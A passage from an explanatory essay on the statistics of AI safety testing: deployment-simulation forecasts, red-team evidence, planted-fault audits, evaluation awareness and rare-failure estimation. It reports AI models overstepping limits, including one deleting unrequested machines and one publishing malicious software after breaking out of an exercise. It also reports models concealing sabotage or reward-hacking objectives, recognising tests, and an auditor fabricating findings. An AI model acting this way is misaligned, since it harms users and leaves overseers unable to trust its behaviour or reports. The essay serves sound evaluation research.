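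*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes where this approach is weakest. Two thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3 per cent contain only a greeting. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to work in the background, than for the rest. The public conversations still brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate.

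They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 judging the replies. Eleven of the models had also been through Petri, a tool from the rival company Anthropic that tests models in invented scenarios with higher stakes. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake, or that both tests may mostly measure common faults such as overconfidence. They also worry that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

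Outsiders can use WildChat to make forecasts without OpenAI's data if a developer gives them access to a model before release. They still can't check those forecasts, because only the developer can count what happens in its private traffic. OpenAI itself measured how accurate the WildChat forecasts were, and nobody has shown that they would be equally accurate for another company's models.

### Later forecasts

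OpenAI has continued to use the method, and included forecasts in the GPT-5.5 system card in April 2026, but it called the simulation experimental and warned that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". One forecast was that 56 in every 100,000 replies would break the rules on harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the company couldn't fairly compare its old forecasts with the real rates because the simulation had changed so much since April. OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. Its new forecast for harassment, for GPT-5.6 Sol, was 8.6 per 100,000. The company found no significant difference between Sol and GPT-5.5 in this category, so most of the drop from 56 must come from changes in the measurement or the traffic. Improving the simulation was a reasonable response to the errors with GPT-5.4, but OpenAI could have kept the old version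 and used it to check the old forecasts.

The same card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), describes two improvements. OpenAI compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that a fault affecting both would partly cancel out. It also checked the simulation before release by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error in that check was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content. For misaligned behaviour it was a factor of 1.5, and several of the errors were too large to be due to chance.

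The main forecasts were that forbidden sexual content would rise by 40 per cent and bad responses about mental health would fall by about as much. OpenAI tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so it could expect one false alarm for every ten categories that had not changed.

The forecast that came closest to a successful test concerned use by OpenAI's own staff. In simulated coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one real case inside the company, a user had authorised it to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI reports that its monitoring of internal use found an increase similar in size to the simulated one. This is encouraging, because the simulation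 predicted a change for the worse and the change occurred. But the forecast was less risky than it sounds, because some of the replayed tasks came from staff who were already using an early version of Sol, and the company published the forecast and the outcome together.

In September 2026, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's replies for serious misbehaviour and 73 of Sol's. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of the tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed these signs, Astra still had 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. The flag counts come from simulations, so they amount to a forecast that Astra will misbehave about half as often as Sol in real internal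 use.

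## How can one tell whether a safety test would have caught a failure?

In OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehavior. Any low count or clean result could have either explanation. To choose between them, testers need to know how often the test catches an unsafe model and how often it raises an alarm about a safe one. They can measure both rates by running the test on models whose faults they already know.

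### How much a clean result is worth

Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful behaviour from a model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, starts from two probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that a red-teaming procedure gets harmful behaviour out of an unsafe model. The other, q₀, is the chance that it does so with an acceptably safe one. If n independent trials produce no harm, then

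likelihood ratio (unsafe to safe) = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

evidence for safety, in bits = n × log₂[(1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁)]

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. Three procedures show how the formula works:

| q₁ | q₀ | Chance of a clean trial, unsafe model | Chance of a clean trial, safe model | Bits per clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
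| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the top row, a clean trial is nine times as probable with a safe model as with an unsafe one (log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits). Someone who had thought a safe and an unsafe model equally likely would now give the model a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe. In the bottom row, the procedure nearly always produces a harmful result, perhaps because the grader also flags harmless answers, so a clean trial happens only by chance.

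Red-teamers often report only how frequently their attacks succeed, and that figure isn't enough to tell these procedures apart. Severity doesn't separate them either, because it is the chance of exposing an unsafe model, which is 0.9 in every row. Mayo's account also requires the result to agree with the claim, and this condition rules out the bottom row. A safe model would fail that test nine times out of ten, so passing it hardly agrees with the claim that the model is safe.

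To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a model they know is capable of the harm. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers must first be sure that some model is acceptably safe. If they can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit in the formula to get a cautious answer.

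Testers can also overstate n. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. To run a second trial, the expert has to start from scratch.

### Photographs without the Sun

Eddington had one kind of control, his check plates, which were night photographs of the stars around Arcturus. The Sun was nowhere near those stars, so any apparent deflection would have come from the equipment or the measuring. He found no deflection on the check plates like the one on the eclipse plates, which was evidence that the telescope did not produce false positives.

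Eddington had no positive control, since nobody could bend starlight by a known amount and see whether the telescope recorded it. His check was also reliable only to the extent that conditions at night matched those during the eclipse. For example, check plates taken at Sobral two nights before the eclipse, when the astrographic telescope was still in focus, would not have shown the blurring that affected the eclipse plates.

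AI testers can use both controls. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tried to detect changes in a model's behaviour after further training. As a counterpart to the check plates, Kaplan put the same questions to the same model twice, so the true difference was zero. One set of 180 questions tested whether a model turns down resources or influence beyond what its task needs. On that set, the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded zero for two of 40 model versions, about as many as expected by chance.

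For a positive control, Kaplan trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. The table gives the change in acceptable answers to the questions about resources and influence, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
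|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reasons before answering | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning switched off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test was precise enough to detect a change of about 3 points 80 per cent of the time, yet it missed the damage in a model trained on advice that was 75 per cent harmful. The same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Operators switch reasoning off to save time and money, so a developer who tests only the default setting could pass a model that behaves badly for some customers.

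Kaplan's experiment shows why a figure for q₁ needs a description of the settings that produced it, although the experiment used only two small models and larger ones may respond differently. The figure also depends on the kind of harm tested. With Kaplan's 35 questions about plainly harmful requests, only changes of at least 11 to 23 points could be reliably detected, so finding no change there would be weak reassurance.

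### Searching for planted faults

Testers can also measure how well a whole investigation works by having one team train a known fault into a model and others search for it without being told what it is. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of reward hacking, or earning reward in training in ways the designers did not intend, and trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

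The result shows that investigators can find a fault a model has learned to conceal, but four teams are too few to establish how often they would. Three of the four succeeded, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 19 to 99 per cent for the success rate.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, used a similar game to check Anthropic's audits. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to classify the five models. He classified all five correctly, which someone tossing a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing.

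On its own, the automated auditor exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but its summary left this out. Their average scores did not stand out either, because the benign models also misbehaved in many small ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The audit needed his help even though this was a fairly easy case, since the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

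Sheshadri and colleagues made the search harder. They built 56 models, one for every combination of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, two ways of planting them, and two ways of training the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator's average success rate across the available tools was 51 per cent for the easiest type of model and 22 per cent for the hardest. The easiest had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, while the hardest had learned it from example conversations and then received stronger training against confessing. One tool raised the rate to 87 per cent on the easiest type, but no tool helped much on the hardest.

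If a developer used these rates as q₁ and assumed, generously, that the investigator never raised a false alarm, a clean result at 87 per cent would cut the odds of a hidden fault by a factor of 7.5. At 22 per cent, the factor would be only 1.3. The developer doesn't know which type its own model resembles, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend trying auditing tools on many kinds of planted fault before relying on them.

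All 56 models were flawed, so the experiment can't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a sound one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) also included sound models. They took 8 programs that predict stroke patients' outcomes, made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, and mixed the two groups. GPT-6 Astra examined every program three times. It could enter patients' details and read the predictions, but could not look inside the programs.

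Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. It also reported about 11 checkable problems per examination, and 60 per cent of these failed a check that the researchers had set in advance. Most of those that failed were real irregularities too small to meet the threshold, but 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that was not in the program. The instructions asked for a list of problems, which may have encouraged over-reporting. An auditor that reports so much is unlikely to give even a sound model a clean result, and someone must check its reports before they can count against the model.

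Training an auditor can make false alarms worse. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first scored each investigation separately, rewarding an AI auditor for investigations that looked concerning or found a planted behaviour. The auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got more reliable results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, but they also had to include models with nothing planted to keep false alarms rare.

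### Would a natural fault be as easy to find?

A planted fault may be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief extra training changes a small part of a model's internal workings, while a fault that develops throughout training may be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions outright, possibly because of how the researchers trained them. Researchers can also plant only the faults they have thought of.

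Some planted faults, however, are harder to find than natural ones. Researchers may train a model specifically to conceal a fault, while a natural one may show up in ordinary use. The success rate on planted faults is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit on the rate for natural ones.

Anthropic describes a natural failure that its audits missed. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but the exercises were set up wrongly and left them connected. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The company writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

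Anthropic then built a simulated version of that exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. Before the incidents, the company had never tried an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. Its earlier tests therefore had little chance of revealing this fault, however good they were at catching others.

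The new exercise is a useful positive control for the same fault in later models. But Anthropic designed it after seeing the failure, and OpenAI also knew about calculator hacking before it showed that its audit would have found it. A developer can't tell from a high success rate on a known fault how likely its audits are to find the next one.

### When a model recognises the test

Models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. This ability or tendency to recognise tests, called evaluation awareness, can make any safety test less likely to catch a failure, even a test that has worked well on planted faults.

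OpenAI's researchers measured how well GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They showed a separate copy of the model complete records of its work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that the copy recognised 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in every group of traditional tests, and flagged only 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" were typical signs of a test. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

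These figures measure what GPT-5.2 could recognise when asked directly. It raised the subject much less often unprompted. In two groups of tests for misaligned behaviour, its written reasoning explicitly mentioned a test in 1.2 and 26.8 per cent of cases, compared with 0.018 per cent in real conversations. These percentages are probably too low as a measure of recognition, because some of it may never appear in the written reasoning.

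Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI's deployment simulation does, removed most of the difference. On all three measures of awareness, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. This is a strong argument for the method, even though its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change.

Models other than GPT-5.2 can also tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The probability that a model gave a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

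The choice of examples affects the exact figures and could change the ranking, because every judge found real conversations with Claude models less like tests than those with other companies' models. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. They recommend publishing a measure of test awareness with every safety result, which would at least help readers see which clean results to doubt.

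A model's recognition of a test doesn't prove that the result is wrong. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that detecting a test and changing behaviour because of it can diverge substantially. In Kaplan's experiment, harmful training affected answers to the most test-like questions at least as much as answers to the others. A tester who finds that a model recognises a test still has to check whether this changed the model's behaviour.

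If the model recognises that it is being tested, a clean trial can provide much less evidence. Kaur notes that a q₁ measured on a reference model will then be too high for the model under test. Suppose that q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, but an unsafe model recognises half of the trials and behaves like a safe model in those. The procedure then elicits harm from it only half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1), and a clean trial provides 0.85 bits of evidence instead of 3.17.

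Testers could make up for that by running more trials, as long as the model's chance of recognising each trial as a test is independent of the others. But suppose an unsafe model has an even chance of recognising all of them. Half of such models would then do as well as a safe one however many trials the testers ran, so good results across the whole series could never provide more than one bit of evidence that a model is safe.

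*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of an advanced model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. Evaluators could state in advance how much recognition of the test would make a clean result inconclusive, a kind of rule the astronomers lacked for their blurred plates.

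## Can a test before release support the claim that a rare disaster will not happen?

In 1919 the rival theories predicted different deflections, so a good enough photograph would favour one of them. Rival claims about rare disasters predict almost the same test result. Suppose one person thinks that a chatbot will give usable instructions for a nerve agent in one conversation in a billion, and another thinks one in ten million. If testers hold 10,000 conversations, the first person expects no failures with a probability of 99.999 per cent and the second with 99.9 per cent, so a test without failures favours the first view by a likelihood ratio of only 1.001. Yet over ten billion conversations the first expects 10 failures and the second 1,000.

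### What a clean run rules out

If a system fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set this chance to 5 per cent:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −3.00
- p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

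After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Kaur traces this rule, called the rule of three, to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

If a test of one million conversations produces no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore 3 in a million, or 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The true rate could be zero. But a system that fails on average once in a million conversations has a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test, and would then fail about 1,000 times in a billion conversations.

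The developer would need a billion test conversations without a failure to bring the limit down to 3 failures in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) says people send language models billions of queries every day, so a billion conversations may be less than a day's use. Even OpenAI's search for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 had a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent, or 30,000 replies in a billion. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says traditional tests remain crucial for rare risks.

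### How far a clean result can change someone's mind

Kaur calculates the most that a test of a given size could change the odds between two hypotheses, and calls this its evidential ceiling. For a clean result, Kaur usually compares a worrying rate of harm with half that rate, because a 50 per cent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, a clean run gives

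likelihood ratio (higher rate to lower) = (0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77

Someone who had thought the two rates equally likely would still give the higher one a 44 per cent chance.

The same 520 prompts are a good test for a common harm. If the two possible rates are 1 and 0.5 per cent, a run with no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One failure would still favour it by about 7 to 1, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. A model that does harm 1 per cent of the time has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least that many prompts. Developers can therefore certify that common harms are below a stated rate, so it is wrong to dismiss these tests altogether.

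The number of clean trials needed grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer:

| Purpose of the test | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Keep the chance of wrongly passing a model with this rate below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cut the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

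A regulator would need the last row if it began with even odds and thought releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

If a developer can run 100,000 trials, the boundary is at a rate of about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that, even a test with no failures can't halve the odds of the worrying rate against a rate half as high. The exact figure depends on Kaur's choices. Comparing the worrying rate with zero instead would lower the boundary to 0.7 in 100,000, and running ten times as many trials would lower it by another factor of ten. Neither change would bring the boundary close to one in a billion.

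The ceiling also assumes that the trials are independent, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

A test with no failures also gives no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the test prompts resemble what users will ask. Kaur found that the prompts in two popular test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real requests. Those requests came from ordinary users, though, and the test sets may be closer to what attackers write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

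### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. That was reasonable, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who begins with no opinion about how often a program fails. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, this observer should put the chance that it runs for at least another t hours at

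t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours without failing, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

An observer who already thinks well of the program needs less testing, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that opinion. An observer who concludes from 1,000 hours of testing that the program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have more or less believed this before the tests began.

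Finding and fixing faults doesn't remove the problem either, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

By 2011, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulation and the program that judges the results can be trusted. They also said they had never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing people can pay for.

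### Extrapolating from near-failures

Testers can learn more from each trial if they measure how close the system came to failing. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request 999,999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They can often calculate this directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words, even if it never misbehaves during the test. The forecast then takes three steps:

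1. Measure the elicitation probability of each test query and keep the ten highest.
2. Plot these on a scale where they should lie close to a straight line, and fit the line.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in real use.

On this scale, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁹ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the forecast is 10⁻⁴ for 10,000 queries and about 1 in 460 for 100,000.

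Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of as many as 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, so they did not count other ways of giving the same help. The forecasts never covered more than about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and the test queries came from the same source as the ones being forecast.

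The method did worse in a later test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts from WildChat marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they extrapolated from 250 prompts to only 2,050 and were wrong by a factor of about 60.

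According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the forecast assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that are riskiest in use. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of these, while ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. If the model's responses to ordinary prompts are poor evidence of how it responds to the rare ones, no method of extrapolation will help.

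They therefore propose training the model until its worst failures fall where the line predicts. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the average squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. A version designed to change the model as little as possible also improved the forecasts on the toxic WildChat prompts. The idea is attractive, but the language models they tried it on were fairly small, and the training can use only the kinds of prompt the developer has collected.

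### Provoking failures and correcting for it

Testers can also make failures more common and then correct the count, a method called importance sampling. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives one once in 10. Each harmful answer from the altered model then counts as one thousandth of a failure. In 500 attempts, the altered model gives about 50 harmful answers, which count as 0.05 failures. Dividing 0.05 by 500 gives the correct rate for the original model, 1 in 10,000. Testing the original model 500 times would probably have produced no harmful answers.

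Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. They also showed that testing each request only once can be misleading. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, always chose its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

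Another small model, Phi-4, had about a one in a million chance of answering a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers reworded the request, without trying to trick the model, the chance rose to 19 per cent. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to people who ask for the same thing in different words.

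The correction works only if the altered model produces all the important kinds of failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the altered model rarely produces one kind, a few answers can receive enormous weights, or the estimate can collapse. For example, if half of the original model's harmful answers are in French and the altered model almost never writes French, the estimate will probably be half the true rate, and the testers will get no warning.

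Searching for dangerous prompts can fail in a similar way. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest behaviours, which makes their estimated probability zero. A developer could easily mistake that estimate for evidence of safety.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, leave the model unaltered and repeatedly shift their sampling towards unfinished answers that seem to be heading for harm. This works best when a harmful answer gives some early sign. Angell and colleagues' method also needs access to the model's weights, so most outsiders can't use it on a commercial model. All of these estimates are only as reliable as the judge that decides what is harmful. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures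 may itself be dangerous.

### Failures of a kind nobody has seen

The methods above estimate how often a system will fail in a way that someone has already thought of. To estimate the chance of a new kind of failure, statisticians can use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. A naturalist who has recorded many animals can use it to estimate the chance that the next one will belong to an unrecorded species.

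Suppose a developer watches a coding assistant in 200 sessions:

| What happened | Sessions |
|---|---|
| No failure | 180 |
| Deleted the wrong file | 12 |
| Falsely reported that tests had passed | 5 |
| Three other failures, each seen once | 3 |

We can estimate the chance that the next session will show a new kind of failure by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions, which gives 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. This works because, if we compare each session with the other 199, only the three with one-off failures show a kind of failure that the others don't.

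This is an estimate, and a cautious developer wants an upper limit. The developer will also want to keep checking the limit and stop testing once it is low enough, but an ordinary 95 per cent limit fails more than 5 per cent of the time when used this way. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an imaginary gambler who bets before each session that no new kind of failure will appear. The odds are set to be fair if the chance of such a failure is, say, 10 per cent. As long as the true chance is at least that high, the gambler can't expect to profit and has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20. If the gambler does reach 20 dollars, the developer can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance is below 10 per cent.

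Li and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which they had found 538 kinds of failure. The true chance of a new kind of failure started at about 15 per cent and fell slowly. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that this chance was below 10 per cent. Using an imperfect AI grader and checking only some of its labels cut the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

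These results help a developer decide whether to keep testing, but a 10 per cent limit is far too high to rule out rare disasters. The rule of three applies here too, so a planned run of n sessions without a new kind of failure leaves an upper limit of about 3/n. Testers can concentrate on risky tasks, as long as they know how much more often these appear in the test than in real use. If medical tasks make up 1 per cent of use and 20 per cent of the test, each new failure on one of them counts as a twentieth of a failure. But the method treats a misplaced file and a lethal mistake alike. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no method based on sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

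### Evidence from outside the test

Kaur concludes that for harms below the boundary, people should stop asking for larger test sets and require other kinds of evidence. Littlewood and Strigini examined several of these in 1993 and found that each has its own limits.

A developer's good record is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and this assumes that the new product is like the old ones.

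Independent safeguards are more promising. Suppose testers show that a model produces a given kind of harmful reply at most once in 10,000 attempts, and that a separate filter misses at most one such reply in 1,000. By the rule of three, showing both takes about 33,000 trials without a failure. If the model and the filter fail independently, such a reply reaches a user at most once in ten million attempts. Testing that rate directly would take 30 million trials.

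However, in experiments, programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A disguised request might likewise get past both the model and the filter. If the filter misses half of the harmful replies that such requests produce, the combined rate falls only to 1 in 20,000. Testers should therefore try the filter on harmful replies the model actually gives, which they could collect by importance sampling.

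A developer might also argue that a failure is impossible, for example because the model lacks knowledge that the harmful task requires. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini distinguish evidence that a system has no faults from evidence that it fails at a low rate. A model that fails once in ten million attempts will fail about 100 times in a billion. But if there is a 99 per cent chance that the model can't cause the harm, there is at least a 99 per cent chance of no failures, however many people use it. The remaining 1 per cent chance that it can cause the harm may still be too high if the harm is catastrophic.

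Proofs could provide some of this evidence, but they apply to a formal description of a system, which may differ from the system people use. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that an AI system trained only to predict, and never rewarded for the effects of its predictions, is very unlikely to develop dangerous goals. The paper proves an upper limit on that probability, but the limit depends on assumptions about how training works and how rare dangerous predictors are. The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

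The most practical answer may be to rely less on the AI system. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however well it had done in tests. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. An AI developer could likewise assume that the model will sometimes fail and limit the damage a single failure can cause, for instance by not letting the model act alone where one mistake could be disastrous.

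If all this evidence together is still not enough, Littlewood and Strigini think people can keep the system out of use, deploy it with limited confidence, or relax the requirement. They regard relaxing the requirement as a social and political decision about how much risk is acceptable, and would rather people made it openly than overstated what the technical evidence can prove.

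## Can AI behaviour be calculated from a theory, as the deflection was?

General relativity predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds with no adjustable parameters, but no theory of AI systems makes predictions in this way. The closest thing is a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as its developer uses more computing power to train it.

Scaling laws have produced some accurate forecasts, but their constants come from fitting a curve to the errors of earlier models. An astronomer with no theory could similarly measure the deflection at two, three and four solar radii, notice that it halves when the distance doubles, and extend the curve to the Sun's edge. The astronomer would also arrive at 1.75 arcseconds, but would have no reason to expect a redshift in the Sun's spectrum and would not know whether the curve still holds near a much denser star.

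### How a scaling law makes a forecast

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

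Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the law:

L(C) = c/C^γ + h

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c and γ are positive constants. The last term, h, is the loss that remains however much compute is used, since text is never entirely predictable. The developer trains several small models by the same method, finds the constants that best fit their losses, and then enters the compute planned for the large model into the formula to predict that model's loss.

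Many researchers leave the floor out of their scaling laws. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published laws and finds that nearly all of those without a floor have an exponent of about 0.05. At that exponent, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

The choice of formula can matter more than the small models reveal. Suppose a developer has three small models and considers two curves (the numbers are imaginary):

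| Compute | Loss with no floor, γ = 0.05 | Loss with a floor of 0.81, γ = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.50 | 1.64 |

On the small models, the curves differ by at most 0.014, which would be easy to mistake for noise. At 10,000 times the compute of the largest of these models, they differ by 0.14.

### Forecasts made in advance

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company forecast the model's final loss shortly after training began, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a 10,000th of the compute. The law it fitted to their results included a floor below which the loss can't fall. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The forecast was highly accurate, although the report shows this on a graph without stating the size of the error. The report also omits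 the amount of compute, so outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation.

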